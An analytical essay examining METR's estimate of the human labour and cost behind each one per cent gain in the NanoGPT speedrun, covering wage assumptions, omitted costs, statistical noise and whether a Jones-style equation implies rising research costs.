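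The $150 hourly wage is also an assumption. It corresponds to $300,000 a year, which METR describes as a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. Speedrun contributors did not earn this wage. The hobbyist behind *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* ended up losing money, and the Yale students entered as part of a course. The $2,500 is therefore an estimate of what a company would pay if its own junior researchers needed the same number of hours. They might need fewer because they have colleagues to ask and better equipment, or more because volunteers can choose problems that suit them and stop when they run out of ideas.

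The price changes in proportion to the wage. At $75 an hour, 16 hours cost $1,200, and at $300 they cost $4,800. Instead of choosing a wage, Anthropic's study of Claude conversations matches each task to an occupation and uses the official American wage statistics. Its average task takes 1.4 hours and costs $55, which implies about $39 an hour and would put a one per cent speedrun gain at roughly $630. That rate is an average over many occupations, including teaching and food preparation, and few people who earn it could write a GPU kernel. Still, a fourfold difference between two defensible ways of choosing a wage is larger than the whole bootstrap interval. Hours are therefore safer for comparing problems or years, and readers can apply whatever wage fits their purpose.

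### Other ways to count the effort

METR's approach suits a public contest with volunteers. Researchers studying other problems may have better data, but the alternatives do not all measure the same thing.

| Method | What it measures | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and a language-model judge | Remembered hours, extended to all records | Public code and a few contributors | Few interviews, and failed work leaves little trace |
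| Payroll | All paid time, including failures | Confidential staff costs | People divide their time between projects |
| Headcount | Person-months | Commit histories and a survey of developers | Says little about part-time or unpublished work |
| Time diaries and activity logs | Hours as people work them | Records kept from the start | Logs miss thinking and reading |
| Prizes and bounties | What a sponsor will pay | The prize rules and the results | Hours of losing entrants stay hidden |
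| Expert surveys | What people expect a gain to cost | Willing experts | Forecasts of effort are often wrong |

Payroll is the most direct measure for a company that tunes its own training recipe. The company adds up the salaries of the people on the task over a period in which it also measured its gains, so the total includes dead ends, meetings and thinking time. METR considers it simplest to ask an organisation roughly what it spends on salaries and computing and what returns it expects. Companies rarely publish such figures, and they would have to decide how much of a researcher's salary to assign to training speed when the same person also works on data or evaluation.

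Open-source projects have no payroll, but their histories show who contributed and when. *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software* (Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2022) used these histories to estimate the person-months spent on six large projects. The study counted each developer's commits, or saved sets of changes, over six months. More than 1,000 developers also answered a questionnaire about whether they worked on their project full time. From their answers, the study found the number of commits that best separated full-time developers from the rest in each project. It counts each developer above this threshold as a full-time worker and each developer below it as a fraction of one.

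The questionnaire is essential because contributions are very uneven. Robles and colleagues cite an earlier study of Apache, in which 15 of nearly 400 programmers wrote 88 per cent of the code. A simple headcount would greatly overstate the hours spent on the speedrun. If all 38 contributors had worked full time for the 23 months up to April 2026, they would have spent about 146,000 hours, almost 90 times METR's estimate. The threshold method would not help much either. It works for projects with a core of full-time staff who commit regularly, but a speedrun contributor may work for a week, abandon the work and leave no commit in the public repository.

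Researchers don't have to rely on memory if people log their hours as they work, but the logging has to start before the work does. Software can keep an approximate log. For its February analysis, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which a staff member sent a coding agent at least one message. This method would have captured little of the 20 hours spent finding the idea for record 34, unless the contributor was messaging an agent throughout.

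The result also depends heavily on assumptions about the gaps between entries. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) reconstructed the human time behind a project in which an operator directed coding agents, mostly during a competition, from a log that contained 483 operator inputs. The estimate was 6.8, 24 or 60 hours, depending on how much of each reply the operator was assumed to have read, and how fast. Even a minor change, allowing five minutes instead of none for reading replies that were missing from the log, raised the middle estimate from 20 hours to 36. This ninefold range is much wider than the ranges that METR's two contributors gave from memory, so a log without a diary is not necessarily better than an interview.

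Prizes give an exact figure for the value of a gain, in money rather than hours. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* pays people to compress a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia into a smaller file than the current record. An entry that beats the record by x per cent earns x per cent of a nominal €500,000, so the posted price of a one per cent gain is €5,000. The rules also give this rate as about one euro for every 230 bytes saved, and they require an improvement of about a megabyte, which is close to one per cent. A similar minimum in the speedrun would have excluded many of the records since number 19.

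A bounty shows what the gain is worth to the sponsor, which may be more or less than it costs to produce. If nobody claims the money for years, contestants probably expect the work to cost more than it pays. A winner may have worked partly for reputation or for fun, as speedrun contributors do without any prize money. Dividing the prize by the winning improvement also leaves out the losers' time. In Netflix's $1 million contest for better film recommendations, one team spent over 2,000 hours on an improvement of 8.43 per cent, according to MathWorks. At METR's wage, that team's labour alone was worth more than $300,000, and many other teams were working on the same problem.

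Surveys take the least work. Experienced people can estimate how long they would need for the next one per cent, even on a problem with no public history. But the developers in Anthropic's comparison predicted the length of individual tasks only moderately well, even though they knew their own code, and searching for an unknown improvement is harder to plan than an ordinary programming task. Survey answers can also differ systematically from other estimates. When METR asked several of its staff how much faster they had worked with a coding agent, every answer was lower than the language-model judge's central estimate.

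## Costs that the hour count leaves out

METR's estimate of 16 hours per one per cent gain covers work that contributors could tie to a particular record, including failed attempts. It excludes general thinking, the research behind borrowed ideas, computing, and the work of people who never set a record. METR accepts that it probably underestimated the human effort. Some of the missing costs are small, but at least one could double the cost of each one per cent gain.

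### Background thinking and learning

One of the two contributors METR interviewed, who had set 18 records, estimated that he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas. He did not assign this time to any one record, so it is not included in the 142 hours METR collected for six records. Spread evenly over his 18 records, it comes to about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per record that the two contributors reported.

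If every record since number 19 had needed as much background time, the 63 records would have taken another 1,750 hours. Each one per cent gain would then have taken 37 hours instead of 16, and its cost would have risen from about $2,500 to $5,500. The other interviewee set eight records and gave no separate figure for background time. Even if that figure was zero, the two people's records would average 19 hours of background time each, and the labour per one per cent gain would still nearly double, to about 30 hours.

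The 500 hours appear only in the appendix to METR's study. According to the main text, one contributor spent "several days across a year" on this kind of thinking and talking, but 500 hours is more than 60 eight-hour days. If "several days" meant five, background time would add less than two hours to the labour needed for each percentage gain. METR does not explain the difference. The appendix is probably closer to what the contributor said, since it lists the answers question by question, but 500 is such a round number that it is plainly a guess.

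A company would not have to pay for all of this background time, since salaried researchers also think about their problems on the train home. But they usually discuss ideas with colleagues during working hours, so a company budgeting from METR's price should add at least part of the background time.

The hour count also leaves out time spent learning. The same contributor's first record took about 70 hours, most of which he spent learning the code and the submission process. None of the six records in the interviews took that long, so METR's average does not include it. Spread over 18 records, the 70 hours add only about four hours to each, but for someone who sets a single record, learning may be most of the work. About 27 people joined the contest after record 20. If each had needed 70 hours to get started, the total would be about 1,900 hours, more than METR's estimate for the whole contest.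 Most of them probably needed less, and a company with a stable team spends this time only once per person.

### Research done elsewhere

The hour count excludes the labour that went into the papers and libraries contributors use. This is a large part of why METR's language-model judge estimated that an imported gain took about an eighth as much labour as an invented one.

One way to value the free research is to ask what the same progress would have cost without it. The judge's figure for inventions is about 16 hours per one per cent, or 25 after METR's correction. If contributors had invented everything since record 19 at that price, the average would have been 25 hours instead of 16. This is probably too low, because the inventions in the contest are the ones that its contributors were able to make. Few of them could have written a new version of PyTorch, yet upgrading to one cut the training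 time by 2.4 per cent in record 25 and by 1.1 per cent in record 66. (Upgrades do not always help. One in May 2025 made the unchanged recipe about half a per cent slower.)

The alternative is to include the hours spent on the papers behind each record, but this gives absurd answers. Record 38 took a more accurate formula for Muon from a paper and gained 0.3 per cent. Suppose the paper took 1,000 hours. If all of those hours count towards the record, its total exceeds 3,000 hours per one per cent. If 100 projects use the formula and split the hours equally, the record's share is ten hours, which adds 33 hours per one per cent. Nobody knows how many projects use the formula, and the number keeps growing, so an old record's total would change every year. Some of the speedrun's own hours would also have to be assigned to Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, whose developers used Muon.

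A team deciding whether to spend another month on its training recipe should ignore the labour that went into published papers, because those papers exist whatever the team decides. Someone estimating how much labour the whole field needs should count the work behind each paper once and compare it with the combined gains of everyone who uses the paper. METR's figure leaves this work out, so it suits the team's decision as long as other people keep publishing.

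METR notes that the interviewed records with a clear source in the literature took about as long per gain as the others. This shows only that borrowing saved the contributors little time. The borrowed research may still have taken a lot of work, and METR expects the true effort behind those records to be much larger once the papers' authors are included.

The hour count leaves out work borrowed from other people. Many of the ideas in *modded nanoGPT WR*, by Yale students, came from recent papers, but the students also looked at the leaderboard of parameter-golf, an OpenAI contest. The correction to attention that won them their record had already scored well there, so the contest's entrants had done some of the testing for them.

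### People who set no record

The record table lists only people who succeeded. METR concedes that omitting everyone else biases its estimate downwards, but takes some comfort from the fact that a few people produced most of the speedup. This is weak reassurance, because hundreds of others might have tried even if ten people had made all the progress.

Nobody has counted the hours of people who tried to set a record and failed. METR's estimate of the hours needed for each percentage gain implies about 1,330 hours of work since record 19. Each person who worked full time for a week without success would add 40 hours to that total and raise the estimate by about half an hour, so 33 such people would double it. By February 2025, when the record table named about a dozen people, GitHub users had made 241 copies of the *Modded-NanoGPT* repository. Most of these copies probably involved no serious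 work. Still, if one person for every seven copies later spent a week on ideas that failed, their hours would match METR's total for the period.

Whether to include these hours is debatable. A company that hires ten researchers without knowing which of them will succeed has to pay all ten, which is a reason to count the hours. On the other hand, some of the unsuccessful entrants were probably less skilled than the people a company would hire. Contestants working separately also repeat each other's failures, because the record table does not list failed experiments, and colleagues in one office would avoid much of this repetition. METR's judge had to estimate the time for a single engineer, so its figures leave out duplicated work.

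### Volunteers' time at a market wage

At the average of 24 hours per record, the man with 18 records did about 430 hours of direct work, in addition to his 500 hours of thinking. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, the total is worth about $140,000. He did it for whatever he learned and enjoyed, and paid about $3,000 of his own money for computing. *Modded-NanoGPT* openly offers reputation as the reward for a record.

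A company would have to pay the market wage for the same work, but some of the hours produced things it would not be buying. If half of the 40 hours behind the batch-size schedule are counted towards the blog post that its contributor was writing anyway, the average over the six interviewed records falls from 14.5 to 12.4 hours per one per cent. Unlike most of the other corrections, this one lowers the estimated cost.

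### AI help without credit

By March 2026, METR had counted four records that the official history credits to AI agents (numbers 32, 60, 69 and 72), each with a human co-contributor. The teams behind them did not disclose how much computing the agents used, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed first. Going by the sizes in Brunborg's list, the four records together gained 3.9 log points, about 5 per cent of the progress between records 19 and 82, so leaving them out would hardly change the labour cost of each percentage gain.

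AI help is harder to detect when a record is credited to humans. In August 2026, when five records had been credited to AI, METR noted that unattributed AI use could conceivably explain the faster progress of late 2025 and early 2026. At least one case is public, that of the Yale students, who got some of their ideas from long research sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Others may have used AI to write kernels or analyse experiments without mentioning it. METR's published interview questions cover GPUs, papers and the internet, but not specifically AI tools.

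Help from AI tools could hide a rise in the work needed for each gain. Suppose a one per cent gain took 16 hours in early 2025 and would have taken 32 hours by 2026 without AI, but AI tools halved the hours. Contributors would report 16 hours in both years, and anyone paying only for human labour would see a stable price, although the problem had become twice as hard.

An effect of that size is possible. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of about twofold in one of its own surveys and about fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, though it notes that both reports include cautions. It also cites a 2025 study as evidence that people can do worse with AI help than without it.

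The judge's estimates are a partial check. Its prompt describes an experienced engineer and does not mention AI tools, so the estimates should be closer to the time unaided work would take. They do not rise over the contest either. But the judge's input includes the finished code and very little of the failed work, where an increase in effort would mostly appear.

### Computing costs

The two interviewees each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. The one with 18 records started on a free GPU in Google Colab, an online programming service, and later ran most experiments one at a time to save money. The other mostly rented a single H100 at a discount, until Prime Intellect sponsored more than $3,000 of computing. Both said contributors commonly experiment on one GPU and rent the full eight-GPU machine only for final tests.

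Together they spent $6,000 to $8,000 on computing for 25 records, or $240 to $320 per record. At that rate, computing adds about $180 to $240 to the cost of a one per cent gain, less than a tenth of the $2,500 for labour. METR left computing out of the human costs for this reason, which slightly favours people in the comparison with AI agents, whose costs include GPU time.

More computing might still have been useful, even though the volunteers spent little on it. Someone who runs experiments one at a time has to wait for results and choose carefully what to test. With more GPUs, the same person might have found the gains in fewer hours. A company with plenty of hardware could therefore have a lower labour cost and a higher computing cost than the volunteers.

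### Noise and the cost of checking a gain

Loss and time both vary between runs of the same recipe, so a contributor has to average over several runs to tell a real gain from luck. The random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a gain half as large takes four times as many runs to detect.

For a comparison between an old and a new recipe, the standard formula for the number of runs of each is

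n ≈ 2 × (2.33 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 20 × (σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gain. The 2.33 limits false alarms to one in a hundred, and the 0.84 gives a real gain an 80 per cent chance of passing the test.

In the Yale students' runs, the noise in the loss was equivalent to 0.79 per cent of training time. Training time varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.105 seconds, or 0.13 per cent. The table shows the formula's results for both kinds of noise. For a change that affects the loss, the last column counts all the runs of both recipes, at 80 seconds per run on eight GPUs.

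| Gain | Runs of each recipe, if the change affects the loss | Runs of each recipe, if it affects only the time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 13 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.7% | 26 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.3% | 139 | 4 | 50 |

(With only a handful of runs, the true requirement is slightly higher, because the contributor has to estimate the noise from the same runs.)

Testing a 2 per cent gain, like that of the batch-size schedule, takes eight runs in total, or about 11 minutes on the full machine. Testing a 0.3 per cent gain, like that of record 38, takes 278 runs and more than six hours. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the tests cost about $4 and $150, or $2 and $500 per one per cent gained. The $500 is a fifth of METR's price for labour and covers testing only one idea. Testing ten ideas this thoroughly for every success would cost $5,000 per one per cent gained.

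The contributors had small computing budgets, so they cannot have tested many ideas this way. After a first run to weed out clear failures, the Yale students ran each remaining idea eight times. With eight runs of each recipe, a true 2 per cent gain is almost certain to pass a test at the 1 per cent level, but a true 0.3 per cent gain has only about a 6 per cent chance. Testing with so few runs therefore rejects most small improvements, and the hours spent on them look wasted. Noise raises the labour cost as well as the computing cost.

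The speedrun's own significance test compares the new recipe with the target loss rather than with the old recipe, so the number of runs needed depends on how far the new recipe's average loss is below the target. The students' starting recipe averaged only 0.0006 below it, and an entrant with that margin would need about 36 runs to pass.

Entrants can use fewer runs if they train slightly longer, so that the average loss falls further below the target. With ten runs, the average has to be about 0.0013 below the target, which adds 0.7 per cent to training time at the students' rate for converting loss into time. With 100 runs, it has to be only 0.0003 below, which adds 0.2 per cent. An entrant could therefore cut training time by about half a per cent just by paying for 90 more runs, which is more than the better formula in record 38 saved.

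Changes that only make the same computation faster take little effort to check, because timing noise is low and they are exempt from the loss test. Because of that exemption, nobody noticed that records 23 and 24 had missed the target until the contributor of record 24 ran the statistical tests anyway.

Run times differ between machines by much more than these gains, so only savings measured on one machine count. The students' starting recipe took 80.4 seconds on their development machine and 85.9 seconds on another they rented. When METR tested AI agents, it did more than 40 re-runs of every solution that was claimed to be progress. By the formula above, 40 runs are enough to detect a gain of about 0.6 per cent.

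### Whether the omissions change the trend

METR's general reply is that the dollar figure matters less than its finding that the price has stayed roughly stable. If the true cost were always twice the counted cost, the price would still be stable. This is correct for any omission that stays in proportion to the counted hours, but an omission that grows or shrinks relative to them changes the trend.

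Several of these costs probably changed. Few people seem to have worked on the main track in spring 2025, and many more joined from September, so the number of unsuccessful entrants probably rose too. AI tools improved throughout the period. The cost of checking a gain of a given size fell, because each training run became 57 per cent shorter between records 19 and 82.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each one per cent gain took a constant 16 counted hours, plus 8 uncounted hours in early 2025 and 16 by spring 2026. The total would have risen from 24 hours to 32. If AI tools also saved a third of the work by 2026, the same gain would have taken 48 hours without them, twice the early 2025 total, while METR's figure stayed at 16.

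METR's method could not have detected this, because it applies a single correction factor on the assumption that the judge always misses the same share of the work. The judge would mostly miss failed attempts, so if these took up a growing share of contributors' time, the constant factor would not fully correct for the missed work.

The interviews are some evidence against such a rise, since neither contributor found that gains took more or less time as the contest went on. But one of them was active only from about September to December 2025, which is too short to notice a slow change. To test for one, METR would need to ask about records from before that autumn and from the spring of 2026.

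## Whether the cost of a gain rises as a recipe improves

METR found that the work needed for each further gain in the speedrun did not rise after January 2025, and called this stability "somewhat surprising". Most people who have tuned anything for long expect each gain to take more work than the last. To judge how surprising the result is, METR estimates how many hours would have been needed if gains had become harder, using an equation that economists use to describe research in whole economies.

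### The Jones equation

The equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers should keep growing faster. The economist Charles Jones argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicted this, and changed the model to fit. Applied to the speedrun, with A for the speedup and R for the hours of research per week, his equation is

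growth rate of A = θ × R × A^(−β).

The constant θ is the proportional gain from one hour of research at the start, when A is 1. METR leaves it out because it only sets the units. The exponent β determines how quickly the proportional gain from an hour shrinks as A grows.

One hour of research raises the speedup by a proportion θA^(−β). The hours needed for one log point are therefore

0.01 × A^β / θ,

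so the price of a one per cent gain rises in proportion to A^β. Each doubling of speed multiplies the price by 2^β. If a one per cent gain takes 16 hours now, it will take 32 hours after the next doubling if β is 1, about 23 hours if β is 0.5, and still 16 hours if β is 0.

Adding up the hours over time gives cumulative effort, E. The solution of the equation is then

A^β = A₀^β + βθE,

where A₀ is the speedup at the moment the count of hours begins. Once A^β is much larger than A₀^β, the starting term hardly matters and A is proportional to E^(1/β). A one per cent rise in cumulative effort then goes with a rise of 1/β per cent in speedup, so the elasticity of returns, r, is 1/β. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, use the same approximation and note that it assumes a small A₀. That condition will matter later.

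If β is zero, the solution is instead A = A₀e^(θE). Every hour adds the same percentage to speed, so speed grows exponentially with effort. The elasticity r is not fixed in this case, because it equals θE and rises with every hour.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a graph when only the speedup is on a logarithmic scale, while a power law does so when both speedup and effort are. In a review of ways to measure AI agents, METR describes the constant elasticity of a power law as a common way to express returns to human effort. In its speedrun study, METR also expects the curve to be a power law over a wide enough range, and treats the effort per percentage gain as constant only as a local approximation.

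Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, tests the hypothesis that β = 0 and reports that the evidence is mostly against it. He puts β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole and 0.2 for the density of computer chips. He also raises R to a power, λ, to allow for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, ten people searching at the same time achieve less than ten times as much as one. METR in effect sets λ to 1, which is a generous assumption for a contest whose entrants work separately, though METR's hours leave out duplicated work anyway.

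### A flat price over one doubling

METR argues that β is near zero because the speed doubled between 3 minutes and 1.5 minutes while the labour cost of a one per cent gain stayed about the same, so 2^β is about 1. That labour cost can be split into the size of an average record and the hours behind it. The record times in *Modded-NanoGPT* and Brunborg's list are enough to check the size. For the hours, the table below assumes that every record took 20.5 hours, the judge's average of 13 multiplied by METR's correction factor.

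| Records | Speedup | Log points per record | Hours per log point, at 20.5 hours per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | 1 to 8.9 | 19.9 | 1 |
| 13 to 19 | 8.9 to 14.3 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 20 to 51 | 14.3 to 21.7 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 52 to 82 | 21.7 to 33.3 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 83 to 91 | 33.3 to 40.0 | 2.0 | 10 |

METR is right about the size of the gains. Records 20 to 51 cover 44 log points of progress and records 52 to 82 cover 43, and the average record gained 1.38 log points in both groups.

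The labour needed per log point clearly rose over the whole contest, from about one hour for records 2 to 12 to about 15 hours for records 20 to 51. The typical speedup rose from about 3 in the first group to about 18 in the second. The exponent β would have to be about 1.5 to explain that rise and about zero to explain what came next, so no constant β describes both periods. The most likely reason is that the early contributors were importing published techniques, and the hours needed per log point jumped once they had used up most of the obvious ones.

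METR also remarks that gains of several seconds have become harder to find. This is not evidence that a one per cent gain takes more labour than before, because one per cent of the training time fell from 1.9 seconds at record 19 to 0.8 seconds at record 82.

### How large a rise the data could hide

A modest rise in the labour needed for each percentage gain would be hard to detect. If that labour had risen by 40 per cent over a doubling, β would be about 0.5, since 2^0.5 is 1.41, and r would be about 2. Yet ten doublings at that rate would raise the labour needed 32-fold.

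With β at 0.5 and METR's total hours unchanged, a one per cent gain would have taken about 12.6 hours at record 19 and 19 hours at record 82. The average would have been about 14 hours per log point for records 20 to 51 and about 17 for records 52 to 82. Since the gains per record were the same in both groups, the whole difference would have to come from more hours per record. The judge's uncorrected average would have risen from about 12 hours per record to about 15.

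The judge's estimates have a standard deviation of eight hours. With about 30 records in each group, chance alone could easily produce a two-hour difference between the group averages, so a difference of three would not stand out. The gains are just as variable, with a standard deviation of 1.1 log points around a mean of 1.4. Together, these variations give the ratio between the two groups' hours per unit of gain a standard error of about 25 per cent, slightly more than the 23 per cent difference expected if β is 0.5. A regression that used all 63 records separately would be slightly more precise, with a standard error on β of about 0.5. The data are therefore compatible with a β as high as about 1, at which the hours needed per unit of gain double with every doubling of speed.

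The answer also depends on how one groups the records. In three groups of 21, the average gains per record were 1.49, 1.43 and 1.22 log points. If the hours per record were constant, the hours needed per log point rose by 22 per cent from the first group to the last, and β was about 0.35. This conclusion is weak because leaving out a single record, number 62, the largest of the period, makes the rise 48 per cent and β about 0.7.

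METR reports that the order of the records explains only one per cent of the variation in the judge's hours (an R² of 0.01). That is a correlation of 0.1 or −0.1, which, with a standard deviation of eight hours, still means a drift of nearly three hours between the first record and the last, on an average of 13. METR does not say whether the hours rose or fell.

The judge's prompt stated that the code grows more complex over the contest, that later records therefore take longer to develop safely, and that the judge should use the record number as a signal of this. If anything, this pushed the later estimates upwards, yet they did not clearly rise, which suggests that the labour needed for each further gain stayed flat. Failed work could still have risen, because the judge could not see most of it.

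The interviews cover too few records to establish a trend in either direction. The three earliest records that METR asked about took 46 hours of work for a 2.3 per cent gain, or 20 hours per one per cent, and the three latest took 96 hours for 7.5 per cent, or 13 hours. On these figures, the hours needed for each one per cent fell by a third while training time fell from 154 to 109 seconds. But the earlier group includes record 38, which had two days of unlucky tuning.

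METR would need data covering about two and a half doublings to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a β of 0.5, assuming that records kept the same average size and variability and that the judge's errors did not drift. The period from record 19 to record 82 covers 1.2 doublings. METR calls its conclusion "very weak" and doubts that the effort needed for each percentage gain would stay constant over a wider range.

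### Counting records instead of hours

An analysis by a commenter on the forum LessWrong seems to contradict METR. The commenter plotted the speedrun's training time against the record number, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted straight lines. In a statistical test, the clearest change of slope came at record 12, the switch to FlexAttention, where the slope went from −0.80 to −0.53.

A slope of −0.53 means that doubling the number of records cuts the training time by about 31 per cent. If every record took the same labour, r would be 0.53 and β about 1.9, and the labour needed for a given percentage gain would nearly quadruple with each doubling of speed. METR estimates β at zero from many of the same records.

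Power laws of this kind are common in contests. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* examined 25 categories of video-game speedrunning and found that the improvement in each new record follows a power law in the number of records before it. The pattern helps predict the size of the next improvement, but it doesn't show how much labour each improvement takes, because nobody counted the hours that the players practised.

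In the NanoGPT contest, the record number is an especially poor measure of effort. The six records from the interviews varied eightfold in hours of work. Record 20 combined five changes from six people. If they had entered the changes separately, the number of records would have risen without any extra work.

The numbering also starts at an arbitrary point, because nothing about training a network makes Karpathy's program the natural first record. Under the fitted power law, the gain from record n is roughly 0.53/n, or 2.7 log points for record 20 and 0.6 for record 82. If the organisers had numbered Karpathy's program 101 instead of 1, the same rule would predict a much slower decline in gains.

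Later records depart from the fitted line. If the line continues from record 19 with its slope of −0.53, it predicts gains of 52 log points for records 20 to 51 and 25 for records 52 to 82. The actual gains were 44 and 43. Even as a description of the records, without any claim about labour, a constant percentage gain per record fits this period better.

### Two forecasts for the next doubling

The value of β matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to continue. METR gives no forecast for the next doubling in speed after record 82, from 81.2 seconds to 40.6, but its published totals are enough to calculate one. It estimates that the whole contest took 1,650 hours of work up to that record. At $150 an hour, the $50,000 that contributors had spent by record 19 corresponds to 333 hours, which leaves 1,317 hours between records 19 and 82.

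The simplest forecast assumes a constant price. A doubling is 69 log points, and 69 × 16 is about 1,100 hours, or $165,000.

The other forecast draws a power law through METR's two totals. Between them, cumulative effort rose by a factor of 4.95 and speed by a factor of 2.32, so

r = ln 2.32 / ln 4.95 ≈ 0.53.

By coincidence, this matches the later slope in the LessWrong fit. To double the speed again, contributors would have to multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/0.53), or about 3.7, bringing it to some 6,150 hours. That is another 4,500 hours of work, worth about $675,000.

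Both forecasts use the same two totals, yet one is four times the other. Under the power law, the hours needed for a one per cent gain had already been rising throughout, from about 6 at record 19 to 31 at record 82, with an average of 16. Records 52 to 82 would have taken more than twice as many hours each as records 20 to 51. A rise of 40 per cent per doubling would be too small to detect in METR's data, but the rise implied by the power law should have been visible, unless the judge's errors grew along with it.

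### The problem of the origin

The power law gives a steep rise because it counts effort from 28 May 2024. A power law has to count from the true start of the work, and Karpathy's starting program already drew on years of work on GPT-2, its successors and PyTorch. METR's note of April 2026 cites two estimates of the total improvement since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. Parker Whitfill puts it at about 707-fold in training time on fixed hardware, and Hans Gundlach at about 75-fold in cost. The speedrun accounts for 31-fold of this, so simple division suggests that the recipe had already improved by a factor of between 2 and 23 before the contest began.

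Suppose that the starting program embodied H hours of relevant earlier work. The elasticity is then

r = ln 2.32 / ln[(1,650 + H) / (333 + H)].

Adding more earlier hours reduces the proportional rise in cumulative effort during the contest and increases r. The value of r is 1 with 660 earlier hours and 2 with 2,200. The table shows the results, with 1,317 hours between records 19 and 82 in every case.

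| β | r | Earlier hours (H) | Rise in price, record 19 to record 82 | Hours for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not fixed | no limit | none | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6,800 | 18% | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,200 | 52% | 1,600 |
| 1 | 1 | 660 | 132% | 2,300 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 395% | 4,500 |

Nobody knows the right value of H. The field has spent far more than 6,800 hours on training language models, but most of that work had no bearing on a 124-million-parameter model on eight GPUs, and contributors were still adopting some of the relevant work after record 19. A value of r calculated from cumulative effort therefore means little unless its author explains where the count begins. The labour needed for a recent gain does not have this problem, since it depends only on the hours and progress of the recent period.

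The starting point matters most when β is small. Earlier work enters the solution of the Jones equation through A₀^β, which one can ignore only if it is much smaller than A^β. For the speedrun, A₀ is 1, so A₀^β is 1 for any β. A at record 82 is 33, so A^β is about 780 if β is 1.9 but only 2.0 if β is 0.2. Ignoring the starting point does no harm in the first case but would be a serious error in the second. The formula r = 1/β is therefore least reliable at the small values of β that METR's finding would imply for the speedrun.

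The record sizes and the judge's hours allow β to be anywhere from 0 to about 1, which puts the forecast for the next doubling between 1,100 and 2,300 hours. That range is fairly narrow given how little the data constrain β. Uncertainty about the hours matters about as much as uncertainty about β, since the correction factor alone could lower the hours by a third or raise them by two-thirds.

### What happened after record 82

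The contest has since completed that doubling. Record 92, ten records after record 82, reached 39.9 seconds by October 2026. The forecast of 1,100 hours implies an average of 110 hours for each of those ten records, and the power law implies 450. None of the six records that METR asked about in detail took more than 40 hours. Both forecasts were probably too high, although nobody has published hours for the newer records and record 92 was an unusually large combination of changes.

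Record 93 then cut the time to 6.7 seconds. If each percentage gain had taken the same number of hours, all the progress after record 82 would have taken about 3,900 hours of work. Contributors could conceivably have worked that long between April and October 2026, although nothing suggests that they did. Under the power law, it would have taken about 187,000 hours, or more than 90 working years.

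These records do not show that β is negative. The hints in record 93 draw on far more text than earlier recipes used, and a single idea worth 178 log points is weak evidence of how many hours ordinary gains take. Records 83 to 91 are a fairer comparison. They averaged 2.0 log points each, compared with 1.4 before, so they took fewer than 16 hours per one per cent gain unless the hours behind each record rose by nearly half. However, record 90 alone contributed more than 8 of the 18 log points, and without it the average is about 1.2.

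### Why a price can stay flat

The labour needed for each percentage gain may have stayed flat because contributors improved about as fast as ideas ran out, as the two whom METR interviewed believed. One spent 70 hours on his first record and only about ten minutes on his last, though he warned that the last was not typical. The other built a platform for running experiments quickly. If this is the reason, the problem does get harder, even though the labour per gain stays flat. The balance is fragile, because learning the code and building a platform are one-time improvements, while the stock of ideas keeps shrinking. New contributors would also need more time for the same gain than experienced ones.

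New ideas can also lead to further ones. Record 62 added a table of vectors for pairs of adjacent tokens, which gained 5.5 log points. Three later records in Brunborg's list gained another 2.5 in total by moving the table to the GPU, sending less data between GPUs and changing the signs of the table's entries. Record 53 made the model predict several tokens at once, record 60 sped up that calculation with a dedicated kernel, and record 67 tuned the kernel further. None of these follow-ups was possible at record 19, so a list of possible improvements drawn up in January 2025 would have run out much sooner than the contest did.

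*modded nanoGPT WR* explains why additions are easier to find than replacements. A new optimiser or activation function has to beat a component that skilled people have tuned for months, while an added component only has to be better than nothing. The Yale students tried four alternative optimisers, and all failed because they needed longer to warm up than the run's roughly 1,500 steps. The students then gave each attention head an adjustable temperature, a number that controls how sharply the head focuses. Within 200 steps, training had pushed every temperature back to about 1.0, the existing setting. By contrast, their correction to attention started at zero strength and ended one typical run at an average of 0.57, with a different value for each head. The students concluded that the recipe was "a tight local optimum", but only in the directions already explored.

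Both explanations assume that something offsets the growing scarcity of ideas. Cunningham and Shetty show that a flat price is possible without any offset. They compare research to picking apples from a tree (the full model also includes AI agents, but the human part is enough here). If each hour of searching finds a fixed share, k, of the apples that remain, the fraction left after x hours is

e^(−kx).

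Suppose each hour of research removes the same percentage of the avoidable seconds of training time that remain. Once half of those seconds are gone, an hour saves half as many as it did at the start. If all the training time were avoidable, each hour would cut it by the same percentage, and β would be zero. People would still be right that large savings in seconds were getting rarer.

The weak point is the assumption that all the training time is avoidable. Suppose that F seconds cannot be removed. Research then removes a fixed share of the time above F, and the price of a one per cent cut in the total is proportional to

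T / (T − F),

where T is the current training time. When T is far above F, this ratio is close to 1 and the price is almost constant. As T approaches F, it rises without limit.

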